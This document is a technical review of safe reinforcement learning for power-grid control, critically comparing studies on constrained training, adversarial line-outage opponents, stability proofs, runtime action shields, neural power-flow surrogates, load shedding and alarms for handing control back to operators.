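A smaller share makes CVaR stricter but harder to estimate without more data. A training set of 200 weeks has an 82 percent chance of containing no bad week, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0.5 for every share. CVaR can only give more weight to events that the simulator generates.

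A designer can also limit the probability of a high cost, for example by requiring that in at least 99 percent of weeks the total stay below 1. The example policy passes, since it meets that threshold in 99.9 percent of weeks. This kind of limit ignores how far the total exceeds 1, so the policy would pass even if the total in the bad week were a million. Su and colleagues note that power-system researchers have rarely used probabilistic limits.

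### A limit of zero

Setting the limit to zero removes the averaging problem. Costs can't be negative, so their mean is zero only if every possible week has a cost of zero. A policy that has even one bad week in 1,000 therefore exceeds the limit.

But "every week that can occur" means every week that the training simulator can produce. A storm that the simulator never generates adds no violations during training, however badly the policy would handle it. Training also samples only some of the weeks the simulator can produce, so seeing no violations doesn't prove that the true violation rate is zero.

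A zero limit may also be impossible to meet. In the failure study by Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, apparently no action could have saved the grid in about 8 percent of runs. No policy can meet the limit under such conditions, so the multiplier keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the rest of the objective.

### Constrained training on the 14-substation grid

*RL2Grid* includes two constrained versions of each topology task. The first covers load shedding and islanding, counting 1 for any step where generation falls short of demand and another 1 if part of the grid becomes separated, with a limit of zero. Since these failures end the scenario, the policy has to avoid them in every scenario. The second counts each overloaded line at each step, plus each line that the relays have disconnected, and allows a fixed total per scenario.

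Marchesini and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO on the smallest grid, with 50 actions and planned maintenance but no opponent to cause unexpected outages. It controlled the grid poorly and frequently broke its limits. Its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without constraints. The researchers think this is because the constrained problem is so hard to optimise.

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, divided the 14-substation grid among three cooperating agents and compared them with a single controller. The table shows the average share of the scenario survived on two years of test data, which was 0.18 for an agent that did nothing.

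| Controller | No constraints | Zero limit on load shedding and islanding | Limit on overloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Single controller | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The best constrained version did about as well as doing nothing, and the other three did much worse. The constrained three-agent policies tended to settle on a single layout change that increased spare capacity.

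The researchers nevertheless describe the constraint results as promising. That assessment is doubtful because a short run leaves little time for violations to accumulate. The single controller with the overload limit survived about 80 steps, or less than seven hours of the month, so a low overload count would be weak evidence of safety. With an average survival of 0.19, at least 81 percent of the test scenarios must have ended early, so the zero limit almost certainly failed in most of them.

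The overload constraint may encourage early failure, in the same way as a mostly negative reward. Each extra step can add to the total that the constraint limits, and a blackout stops the count. This could explain why the agents with the overload limit collapsed sooner than those with the stricter zero limit, although the experiments don't test this. Counting every step lost after a blackout as a violation would remove the incentive.

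### Training with an opponent

Penalties and limits change how training evaluates the conditions in the simulator. An opponent changes the conditions themselves. Ideally, training would find the policy that does best against the worst opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over ψ of E[ total reward | π, ψ ]

where ψ is the opponent's policy. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, point out that a controller able to withstand the worst opponent can withstand every other one as well. This holds only for opponents that the rules permit, and only if training really has found the worst.

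The opponent in the 2020 robustness contest was much more limited. It disconnected one line a day, at a random time, for four hours. It chose from ten of the grid's 59 lines and favoured those carrying more current than they usually did. All ten lines also underwent planned maintenance, so the agents had already trained with each one out of service.

Omnes and colleagues then ran agents from both of that year's contests on the 36-substation grid, with and without the opponent.

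| Agent | Contest | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | With opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 | 86% |
| binbinchen | With opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 | 82% |
| lujixiang | With opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 | 61% |
| zenghsh3 | Without opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 | 33% |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | – | 25.75 | 10.76 | 42% |

The agents from the robustness contest kept far more of their score under attack than those from the contest without an opponent. They also did better when not attacked, so some of the difference may come from better design rather than from training with outages. Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent from the contest without an opponent, too few for a firm conclusion.

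They also measured whether the agents had prepared for outages. Their program simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step, with no opponent active, and checked for overloads. The score gave 95 percent of the weight to the worst fifth of the lines, or two lines. An agent lost about 78 percent of the maximum score if one line's outage would cause an overload, and 95 percent if this was true of two lines.

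Only rl_agnet clearly stood out on this measure. For each of the ten lines, an overload was less likely after losing the line with rl_agnet than with the simple reconnection rule. The other two agents from the robustness contest did no better overall than that rule, so their good contest scores probably came from reacting well after an attack. No agent stayed well prepared in the scenarios with the highest demand.

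### A learned opponent

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, replaced the random opponent with a reinforcement learning program that earned reward whenever the controller lost reward. Every 50 steps, the program could cut one line from a set of about a sixth of the grid's lines. The set excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

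A contest-winning agent from 2020 trained for 100 rounds without an opponent and then for 100 more with one. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout on the 36-substation grid, out of a possible 864 (three days). The weighted opponent cuts lines at random but is more likely to cut those carrying the most power.

| Opponent in training | No attack | Random attack | Weighted attack | Learned attack |
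|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training on random cuts helped against random cuts but not against the learned attacker. The fall from 46 to 24 steps against that attacker could be chance, since the figures come from three trained models with standard errors of 8 to 10 steps. Training against the learned attacker improved the results in every column, and the agent completed all ten scenarios when nobody attacked, so greater robustness did not worsen ordinary operation in this experiment.

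Even the best version failed to keep the grid running beyond about a day and a half under each kind of attack. The learned attacker in the final test was the same one the controller had trained against. A new attacker, trained on the hardened controller, might expose other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues left repeatedly training the two programs against each other to future work, so their results don't establish the worst-case guarantee.

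The attacks also changed the ranking of controllers. Without attacks, the winning agent lasted 790 steps and the third-placed agent 451. An attacker trained against the winner cut these to 18 and 98 steps. An attacker trained against a weak controller was much less effective, and the third-placed agent still lasted 409 steps against it. A stress test that uses a learned attacker will therefore be too easy unless the attacker is trained against a strong controller.

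### Later results

Some later experiments found smaller gains. Van der Sar and colleagues found that training with an opponent raised survival under attack by only about one percentage point on the 14-substation grid. They also tried twelve combinations of settings for the rule that restores the original layout, but survival stayed between 4.6 and 5.0 percent of the month in all of them.

Training against an opponent may also speed up ordinary learning. On a 5-substation grid, Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues counted the training steps an agent needed before it could reliably complete a week without attacks. Their agent with the most detailed view of the grid, trained without an opponent, needed 1.45 million and 1.6 million steps for two test weeks it had not trained on. It needed about 0.11 million when trained with an opponent.

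The true speed-up is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Runs that never became reliable count as 6 million steps, and the mean of 1.6 million has a standard deviation of 2.47 million over five runs. One failed run and four runs of about 0.5 million would produce almost exactly these figures. In that case, the opponent made successful runs four or five times as fast and prevented one failure. The tests included no outages, so the comparison measures learning speed, not robustness.

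Other changes to the reward may also make a policy more robust. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) trained policies to pursue the usual goal while also staying close to the original layout and switching less often. They held up better than policies with a single reward when an opponent cut lines at random, up to two or four times a day. This agrees with the evidence that unfamiliar layouts cause failures. However, the researchers picked these policies by how long they kept the grid running, which may explain part of their advantage.

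Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, which relies on search, achieved the strongest of these results. It completed 189 of 208 held-out scenarios (91 percent) in the 2026 challenge, despite the challenge's regional opponents. Learned components the team tried brought no statistically detectable benefit.

### Outages that the opponent cannot cause

A controller can learn to withstand the opponent's usual attacks without becoming robust to outages in general. The 2026 search controller completed more runs by deliberately keeping certain lines disconnected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker able to target another line could exploit the lost redundancy. A learned policy could acquire the same weakness in training, and it would be harder to spot because nobody had written it down as a rule.

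The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over better from hard outages to easier ones than the reverse. However, their random and learned opponents both cut single lines from the same list, so even the successful transfer was between similar events. De Jong and colleagues' tests of unseen outages showed that cutting different single lines can be enough to reduce performance.

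Storm damage is much less like the outages that the usual opponents cause. The 2020 opponent attacked one line at a time from a list of ten, so it could produce only ten patterns of outage. The same grid has 1,711 possible pairs of lost lines and 32,509 possible triples. The opponent described in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* also pauses between attacks and restores each line automatically. After a real storm, a broken line may stay out for days while others fail.

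A designer can prepare a controller for storms by training it on clustered, long-lasting outages built from storm tracks, then testing it on a kind of damage left out of training. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose a similar experiment, training a learned controller against several adversaries. Until someone runs such tests on transmission grids, good results against opponents that disconnect one line at a time are weak evidence of how a controller would perform in a storm.

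### Voltage control

Learned voltage controllers face the same problem with averages, in space as well as time. Su and colleagues describe one that uses Lagrangian training with the cost

C = Σ max( |v − 1| − 0.05, 0 )

where v is the voltage at each bus as a fraction of its nominal value. The cost is zero while every voltage is within 5 percent of nominal. A single bus at 0.80 costs 0.15, and so do fifteen buses at 0.94. The first case could be the start of a local collapse, while the second is a mild dip, but training treats them as equally bad. Limiting the largest deviation as well as the sum would separate them.

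*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) focuses on false measurements. Its controller manages a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 20 solar plants, batteries, capacitor banks and adjustable transformers. The researchers trained one version on accurate readings and two others on readings altered to mislead the controller, each by a different program. One program computes the alteration in a single step, and the other refines it over several. Both limit its size to 0.1.

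Each run lasts 24 time steps. The study uses ten demand profiles for training, two for evaluation and three for testing, and scales them randomly to between 80 and 120 percent. This range easily covers the rise in demand during the 2024 Balkan heatwave. The attacks in the tests have the same settings as those in training, so the tests cover familiar errors on new demand profiles but not larger errors or the loss of voltage-control equipment. Training on false readings alone wouldn't prepare a controller for what happened in Spain in 2025, when generators that had been holding the voltage down tripped.

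### Frequency control and stability proofs

In frequency control, a designer can sometimes get a stronger guarantee by restricting the neural network so that stability follows from the physics. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, the 2020 study mentioned in the first section, aims for such a guarantee. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the resting point, is positive everywhere else, and always falls until the system comes to rest.

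A simplified grid with one frequency shows how the proof works. Let ω be the deviation from nominal frequency, M the inertia of the rotating machines, D the rate at which demand falls with frequency, and p the generation suddenly lost. The controller reduces power by u(ω), and a negative value means that it adds power. Then

M dω/dt = −p − Dω − u(ω)

Suppose the designer builds the network so that u is continuous and never decreases as ω rises. There is then exactly one resting point ω*, where p + Dω* + u(ω*) = 0. Take V = ½M(ω − ω*)² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is

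dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)[ u(ω) − u(ω*) ]

The first term is negative everywhere except at the resting point. The second is never positive, because u(ω) − u(ω*) never has the opposite sign to ω − ω*. The frequency therefore always settles at ω* for any p, including losses far larger than any in training. Neither a penalty nor a limit on average cost can guarantee this.

But the proof doesn't show that ω* is acceptable. Suppose the grid loses generation equal to 5 percent of demand, demand falls by 1 percent for each 1 percent drop in frequency, and the controller's batteries can supply at most 2 percent of demand. Demand has to fall by the remaining 3 percent, so a 50 Hz grid would settle at 48.5 Hz. The system is mathematically stable, but relays would normally have started disconnecting customers by then. If the batteries were large enough to supply 20 percent of demand for each 1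 percent drop in frequency, the same loss would leave the grid at about 49.9 Hz. The proof holds in both cases, so a designer also has to check the reserves.

The proof also assumes that the controller responds instantly, that M and D stay constant, and that the whole grid shares one frequency. A storm can break the last assumption by splitting the network into islands, some with too little generation. Delays in measurement or equipment can make a strong response cause oscillations. Su and colleagues warn more generally that a controller that satisfies its limits in theory may still violate them in deployment, because the model differs from the real system.

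Finally, the proof treats the lost generation as one fixed amount. In the Iberian blackout, generators tripped in several stages as the voltage rose. The frequency equation does not include voltage, so a controller could meet the proof's conditions and still provide no protection against that sequence.

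## Checking actions before they are carried out

Training can make dangerous actions rarer, but it can't rule them out in conditions it didn't cover. During operation, a shield checks the policy's actions before they reach the grid and blocks or replaces any that a model predicts will break a limit. All the results in this section come from simulation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which brought the idea into reinforcement learning, notes that a shield works independently of the learning algorithm. A designer can therefore put the same shield around any policy. The main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and the shield can be no better than that model.

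### What happens to a proposed action

For a congestion controller, each decision goes through these steps:

1. The policy reads the state of the grid and proposes an action.
2. A model, usually a power-flow simulation, predicts the loading ratio of every line after the action.
3. The shield compares the highest predicted ρ with a limit, such as 1.0, or 0.98 to leave a margin.
4. If the prediction is within the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield alters or replaces it.

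The simplest shield rejects the action and substitutes a fixed fallback, such as doing nothing. This can fail badly when the grid is already in trouble. In the three-line corridor, one line has tripped and the other two are at ρ = 1.2. The policy proposes to raise the output of a power plant inside the city by 30 MW now and by another 30 MW in five minutes, which is the fastest the plant can manage. The load on the lines would fall from 240 MW to 210 and then to 180, so ρ would fall to 1.05 and then to 0.9, just in time to keep the relays from tripping the lines. A shield with a limit of 0.98 rejects the first step because ρ would still be 1.05. It does nothing instead, ρ stays at 1.2, and both lines trip.

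The veto failed because it compared the action with a fixed limit and ignored how bad the alternative was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) avoids this by judging each action relative to the safest one available, which is therefore always allowed. For example, a rule might permit any action with up to twice the lowest available risk. If three actions carry risks of collapse of 20, 30 and 60 percent, this rule permits the first two, whereas a fixed limit of 5 percent would block all three.

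Another design is projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists it alongside the safe default as the two usual ways to override an agent. For redispatch, the shield solves

minimise ‖a − ã‖² subject to ρ(ℓ) ≤ 1 for every line ℓ

where ã is the proposed action and a is the one carried out. If the city has two plants that can each rise by 30 MW in a step, and the policy proposes 20 MW from plant A and nothing from plant B, the lines are still 20 MW over their limits. The nearest safe action is 30 MW from A and 10 MW from B, because splitting the missing 20 MW equally changes the proposal least. Projection ignores cost here, so it would choose the same split even if A were far more expensive.

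Projection is harder for switching because a switch is either open or closed. The shield has to search a list of alternatives and count how many changes separate each from the proposed action. Even for continuous actions, designers often use a linear approximation and assume that at most one limit is at risk of being violated at a time. Su and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold in complex systems, and several simultaneous outages can easily push two or more lines over their limits.

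### Barrier functions

A barrier function suits quantities that change continuously, such as frequency. (It is a rule enforced during operation, unlike the logarithmic barrier that some designers add to the training objective.) Let h be the distance to the limit. The filter changes the controller's command only when it has to, and only enough to keep

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

where a is a positive constant. The closer the frequency gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. With a = 2 per second and a margin of 0.02 Hz, the frequency may fall by at most 0.04 Hz per second. Once the margin is down to 0.01 Hz, it may fall by only 0.02 Hz per second. The condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at), which never reaches zero, so the frequency never crosses the limit.

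*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) tested such filters on the inverters that connect solar plants and batteries to a simulated 39-bus grid. The filters supplemented conventional frequency control, not a learned policy. When demand jumped by 525 MW, they kept the frequency within 0.07 Hz of nominal at several inverters where it had fallen further without them.

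The proof covers an ideal filter that has unlimited power and access to the state of the whole grid. Each real filter uses only the local frequency and its rate of change, and an inverter can reach its power limit. In a run with power limits, two inverters reached their maximum power, and the frequency at one of them fell below the band.

The filters also had to react quickly. Violations appeared only when the filter's time constant, which sets how fast it responds, rose above about 0.012 seconds, and they grew as it increased further. They appeared earlier in a detailed simulation than in the simplified model that Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese had used to design the filter, so testing only on the simplified model would have made the filter seem safer than it was.

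*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) adds that, in practice, calculating a rate of change directly from frequency readings amplifies their noise. It also suggests a barrier filter for congestion. The filter would supervise automatic generation control, the system that adjusts power plants to correct frequency and the flows between regions. It would change that system's commands when a line was about to exceed its limit. The paper offers this as a research proposal and gives no test results.

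With any of these designs, an action can pass the check and still lead to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. *RECREG* (2026) addresses this by training a separate backup policy and estimating which actions leave the system in a state the backup can still keep safe. The method assumes that every run starts in such a state. A storm can break that assumption by taking out several lines before the controller can act.

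### A shield for line switching under forced outages

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op. In the hierarchical controller, a high-level policy chooses a general goal for the grid's layout and a lower layer carries it out. The policies were trained with PPO on the 14-substation grid. For the stress test, Malik forced line outages and ran each controller 20 times, with each run lasting up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours of simulated time.

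| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak ρ | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield seems to have helped the plain policy a great deal, but the shielded policy's peak loading in the table still averaged 1.14, well above the limit. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as a hard invariant that holds regardless of the policy's quality or training. A forced outage can overload a line whatever action the shield permits, and a veto cannot remove an existing overload.

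It is also unclear which shield Malik tested. The method section describes projection, which searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one, with a typical limit of 1.0. The appendix instead describes a veto at 0.98 that replaces the rejected action with doing nothing. According to the appendix, the only actions available were doing nothing or disconnecting a single line.

If the appendix is right, the shield may have helped mainly by stopping a poor policy from disconnecting lines the grid needed. A controller that never acted might then have lasted 158 steps or longer. Malik does not report a comparison with such a controller, so how much the shield contributed is uncertain.

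The hierarchical controller's perfect score is even weaker evidence of the shield's effect, because the shield intervened only once every four runs on average. Nearly all of the improvement from 158 to 200 steps must have come from the controller proposing better actions. Malik did not report how the hierarchical policy performed under forced outages without its shield, so the stress test can't show whether the policy needed one.

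Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. All four versions lasted the full 200 steps, including the plain policy, whose peak loading of 0.88 was almost the same as the 0.87 of the complete system. The hierarchical policy without a shield came closest to the limit, at 0.98. The test was too easy to show that the shield or the hierarchy helps on an unfamiliar grid. (The paper gives the grid 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another. The number of lines matches the 36-substation competition grid.)

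Malik acknowledges that the check looks only one step ahead and that catching delayed overloads would require predicting further ahead. One improvement would be to check whether the grid would be N-1 secure after the action, meaning that it could survive the loss of any single line. Van der Sar and colleagues' greedy search took about 2.8 milliseconds per simulation on the 14-substation grid, which has 20 lines. At that speed, testing one proposed action against every single-line outage would take less than 0.06 seconds. With 186 lines it would take about half a second, and somewhat more in practice because larger grids take longer to solve. That is fast enough for a controller that decides every five minutes. But a grid under stress may have no N-1 secure layout that the controller can reach, so the shield would need to favour the action with the fewest dangerous outages instead of rejecting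 every action.

### Two quick checks for frequency control

Frequency control leaves much less time for checking. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) presents a learned controller for secondary frequency control, the correction that adjusts power plants after the first automatic response. The controller is a Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns from past records to predict the next action, given recent history and a desired result. It learned from 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller on a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America. To simulate a grid with a lot of wind power, Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest of the model's 48 generators with wind turbines that provide very little inertia.

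Every tenth of a second, the proposed changes to the power plants go through two checks. The first predicts line flows with a linear formula:

new flow = measured flow + H · Δp

where Δp lists the changes in generation and H gives the share of each change that appears on each line. This takes about 2 milliseconds. For a total change of 300 MW, the formula stayed within about 3.3 MW of a full power-flow calculation, and Shamseldein recommends a safety margin of about 10 MW.

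The second check treats the whole grid as one rotating machine and predicts its frequency over the next second. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, where automatic load shedding starts in this model, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If the proposal fails either check, conventional generation control takes over for that step.

The two checks rejected about 1 percent of proposals in conditions similar to those in training. Shamseldein reports that the learned controller cut the accumulated area control error, a measure of regional imbalance, by more than 99 percent, but the conventional controller's error was already close to zero. The simulator also forces generation and demand to balance at every step, which keeps the frequency near 60 Hz under any controller. Both controllers had the same average lowest frequency, 59.407 Hz. The experiment therefore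 provides little evidence about whether the checks could prevent a frequency collapse.

Because the second check models only one machine, it can't detect generators in different regions swinging against each other. The test grid has an oscillation of this kind between New York and New England, at about 1.87 Hz. At the damping Shamseldein measured, it would take about 6 seconds to halve without control and 2.7 seconds with conventional control. Shamseldein found the same damping with the learned controller as without control, but cautions that a linear analysis can't capture how the network responds to a sequence of states. The learned controller could pass both checks while damping the oscillation less than the controller it replaced. Oscillations were among the factors in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

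Shamseldein also varied the grid's inertia, which determines how slowly its frequency changes after a disturbance.

| Inertia constant | Share of steps under conventional control |
|---|---|
| 5.2 s (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| 3.1 s (main training grid) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 s | 11.5% |

On the original grid, practically all the control came from the conventional controller. That is a reasonable outcome for a shield, but it makes the result there evidence about conventional control, not about the learned policy. Shamseldein attributes this outcome to the policy having specialised in the low-inertia grid. That may be only part of the explanation. The training data included inertia constants from 3 to 8 seconds, a range that contains the original grid but not the 2.1-second grid, yet the shield intervened far more often on the original grid.

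The intervention rate also depended on the training run. In a test of different control intervals, the shield rejected 95 to 100 percent of the actions proposed by a separately retrained version. This rate is important for interpreting a shielded controller's results, because the system can score well even when its learned part contributes almost nothing.

The power-flow solver failed to converge in 19 of the 20 line-outage tests, so those tests gave no result for either controller. Shamseldein attributes the failures to the solver and the grid model's narrow voltage margins. A failure to converge can also mean that the grid has no workable operating point after the outage, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The solver converged in all 20 generator-outage tests, and the shield intervened in about 1 percent of steps. Neither check covers voltage collapse, so the system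 has not been shown to handle the loss of important lines.

In Shamseldein's algorithm and in Malik's appendix, the fallback goes to the grid unchecked. Shamseldein argues that falling back to conventional control limits the worst case to today's industry standard. But if the conventional controller takes over after the learned controller has used up the spare capacity of the fastest power plants, it may do worse than if it had been in charge from the start.

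### Neural networks that replace the simulator

Full simulation becomes slow when a controller has tens of thousands of possible actions. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a graph neural network to predict the highest loading ratio on the grid after each action. When a line gets close to its limit, the network scores every permitted action, and the controller keeps the 64 or 512 with the lowest predictions, depending on the grid. It then adjusts the policy's own score for each of these actions:

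new score = policy score − β · (predicted ρ) / τ

The constants β and τ set how strongly the prediction affects the choice of action. The controller exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities, giving a Gibbs distribution. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, if the policy rates two actions equally and the network predicts ρ = 0.9 for the first and 1.1 for the second, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. The method is weaker than a shield because it makes risky actions less likely but doesn't forbid them.

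The table shows average survival over five unseen test weeks of 2,017 steps each. The strong comparison is a greedy search on the two smaller grids and a specialised competition agent on the largest grid.

| Grid | Plain PPO | With risk predictions | Decision time | Decision time of strong comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 | 2,017 | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 1,391 | 1,774 | 0.92 ms | 184 ms |
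| 118 substations, with line attacks | 113 | 435 | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the 36-substation grid, the method earned about 95 percent of the greedy search's reward in a two-hundredth of the time. On the largest grid, it survived almost four times as long as plain PPO, but the specialised agent lasted longer, at 718 steps. Part of that gap exists because the rules allowed up to three substation changes at once and this controller made only one. Poor predictions may account for some of the rest. Dogoulis and Cordy list better risk predictions on large grids as future work, and they do not report how accurate the predictions were after an attack.

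Choosing the lowest prediction from a long list also creates a bias. If 1,000 actions would all leave the worst line at ρ = 1.05, and the network's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest prediction will be about 0.95 on average. The chosen action then looks safe only because the network underestimated ρ. The bias grows with the number of actions the controller compares. Fully simulating the few best candidates would reveal the error and take little computation. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' search controller already checks its shortlist this way.

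The errors can be much larger on an unfamiliar grid. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* trained three neural power-flow models on grids of 30 to 118 buses and tested them on a 500-bus grid. For each bus, it measured the difference between the predicted power entering and leaving, which should be zero. The error at the worst bus was up to 45 times the average, reaching 775 in a case where the average was 17. Average error is a poor measure of whether a model is reliable enough for a shield, because one badly wrong prediction can cause the shield to miss the line that starts a cascade.

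Two of the three models improved when trained to minimise the power mismatch rather than to reproduce a solver's answers. The third, whose training already included a physical penalty, did not. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training cut one model's error by up to 55 percent. Training on several small grids together still gave worse results than training on the 500-bus grid.

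A shield could use the same mismatch to catch bad predictions during operation, because calculating it doesn't require the correct answer. The shield would insert the network's predicted voltages into the power-flow equations and run a full simulation if the mismatch at any bus was too large. This would catch predictions that break the laws of physics, but not errors in the input data, such as a line listed as connected when it is out of service.

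### When every action breaks a limit

During a severe event, there may be no safe action for the shield to choose. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) gives a simple test for this in a barrier filter. For each safety condition, the filter sets every control to whichever end of its range helps most. If the condition still fails, no command can satisfy it. Even if each condition passes separately, there may be no command that satisfies them all, because two conditions may need the same control to move in opposite directions.

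Their filter then allows a violation but charges for it:

minimise ‖u − ũ‖² + κ‖ξ‖²

Here ũ is the proposed command, u is the command carried out, and ξ lists how much u violates each safety condition. A large κ makes the filter change the command more in order to keep the violations small.

Albustami and colleagues added this filter to conventional controllers in simulations of two standard test grids. After a generator trip, the filter reduced the largest frequency deviation only slightly, from about 0.66 to 0.62 Hz, which was still above the 0.5 Hz limit. When demand rose by 15 percent in one second on the 39-bus grid, the worst voltage was about 11 percentage points outside its permitted band without the filter and 3 points outside with it. When demand rose by 20 percent over two seconds, the simulation without the filter collapsed after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the grid was still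 running when the test ended at 3.8 seconds. Its voltage had left the permitted band, which counts as a violation, but for an operator the result would be a success.

The filter was slowest under stress. In the most severe case, it took an average of 15 milliseconds per step, within the 20 milliseconds available, but its slowest step took 87 milliseconds. A designer needs to decide what the system should do during that delay, such as hold the previous command.

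The formula for penalizing violations determines how harms are ranked, and a poor choice can make an event worse. With a squared penalty on overloads, two lines at ρ = 1.10 receive a lower total penalty (0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02) than one line at 1.15 (0.15² = 0.0225). If the relays then trip every overloaded line, the grid loses two lines instead of one. A logarithmic penalty like the one Su and colleagues describe in a study of emergency load shedding becomes infinite at the limit, so it can't rank actions that all cross the limit.

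Ranking actions by their likely effects is safer. A sensible order would be to avoid a widespread collapse first, then keep supply to hospitals and other critical users, then minimise the number of other customers cut off, then avoid damage to equipment, and only then consider cost. Engineers and operators should agree on this order before an emergency, because there is no time to settle it during one.

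The two remaining lines in the corridor are again at ρ = 1.2, but this time the relays will trip them unless the next action removes the overload. The plant can still add only 30 MW.

| Action | Predicted ρ | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.20 | Both lines trip and the city blacks out |
| Raise the plant by 30 MW | 1.05 | Both lines trip and the city blacks out |
| Raise the plant by 30 MW and shed 10 MW | 1.00 | The lines hold and 10 MW of demand is cut off |
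| Shed 40 MW | 1.00 | The lines hold and 40 MW of demand is cut off |

A shield that could not choose load shedding would pick the second action, which has the smallest violation but ends in the same blackout as doing nothing. Disconnecting about 4 percent of the city's demand keeps the rest supplied, though in practice the controller should shed slightly more to leave a margin. Controllers built for the usual Grid2Op competition rules have not been trained to shed load, because losing any load ends the scenario.

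Load shedding needs a plan, drawn up in advance, that sets out which customers to disconnect, in what order and for how long. The plan should exclude any customers whose loss would make the event worse, such as the gas facilities in Texas in 2021. It must also fit the type of emergency. Shedding load relieves overloaded lines and helps halt a fall in frequency, but it could not stop the overvoltage in Spain in 2025.

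The last layer is protection that does not depend on the controller or its shield. Relays and automatic load shedding act on their own local measurements, so a false reading that causes errors in the policy and the shield won't necessarily affect them. The learned controller should not be able to change their settings or delay them. They can't replace the shield, though, because relays that trip overloaded lines can worsen a cascade, and automatic load shedding starts only once the frequency is already dangerously low. Stress tests should include runs in which the shield fails or receives wrong data, to measure how much of the grid these protections can keep running on their own.

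## Handing control back to human operators

Some emergencies develop slowly enough for a person to take over from a failing controller. Operators can then use knowledge and options that the controller lacks, such as asking a neighbouring grid for help. The main experiments on warning an operator in time were simulations with no real operator. The tools now used in control rooms only give advice, so operators never give up control.

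### What an operator needs in order to take over

Operators first need enough time to take over. In the three-line corridor, the loss of one line leaves the other two at ρ = 1.2, and the relays trip them about ten minutes later. An operator warned only when the first line is lost has those ten minutes to find the cause, choose a remedy and carry it out. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes, which would allow a proper study, and treated the last ten minutes as too late. A useful warning would therefore have to come while all three lines were still in service. The controller could give it as soon as a simulation showed that losing one line would overload the others.

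Even that may leave too little time. In the 2024 Balkan blackout, the first trip left the grid N-1 insecure, and the second followed twelve minutes later. A perfect alarm at the first trip would have given operators about a third of the ideal 35 minutes.

The operator also needs to know where the problem is. A useful message would list the lines likely to overload, the outage that would overload them and the actions the controller has already tried. On a grid with 186 lines, a message that says only that the controller has low confidence is not much help.

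Operators will find it harder to take over a grid whose layout they don't recognise. Lehna and colleagues found that, in the most common kind of failure among agents that switched, an average of 5.5 substations were in a changed layout. Restoring them at one substation per five-minute step would take nearly half an hour, and the grid would have to stay within limits at every step.

A designer can reduce this problem by restricting the controller to layouts that operators have already studied. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, propose a small set of precomputed layouts for different combinations of wind and demand. They consider real-time optimisation impractical for operators because there are so many possible layouts. However, a short list may leave out the unusual layout that would save the grid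 in an extreme event.

Finally, the operator needs recent practice. Suppose an operator handles 200 overloads a year, and a new controller resolves 99 percent of them. The operator then handles only two a year, probably the hardest ones, with very little recent experience.

### The 2021 alarm competition

The 2021 L2RPN competition tested whether agents could warn an operator before failing. It had 100 participants and used 24 week-long test scenarios on the 36-substation grid. About once a day, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. An agent could raise an alarm at any step, and had to identify which of three areas of the grid was in trouble. Operating cost counted for 70 percent of the final score and alarms for 30 percent.

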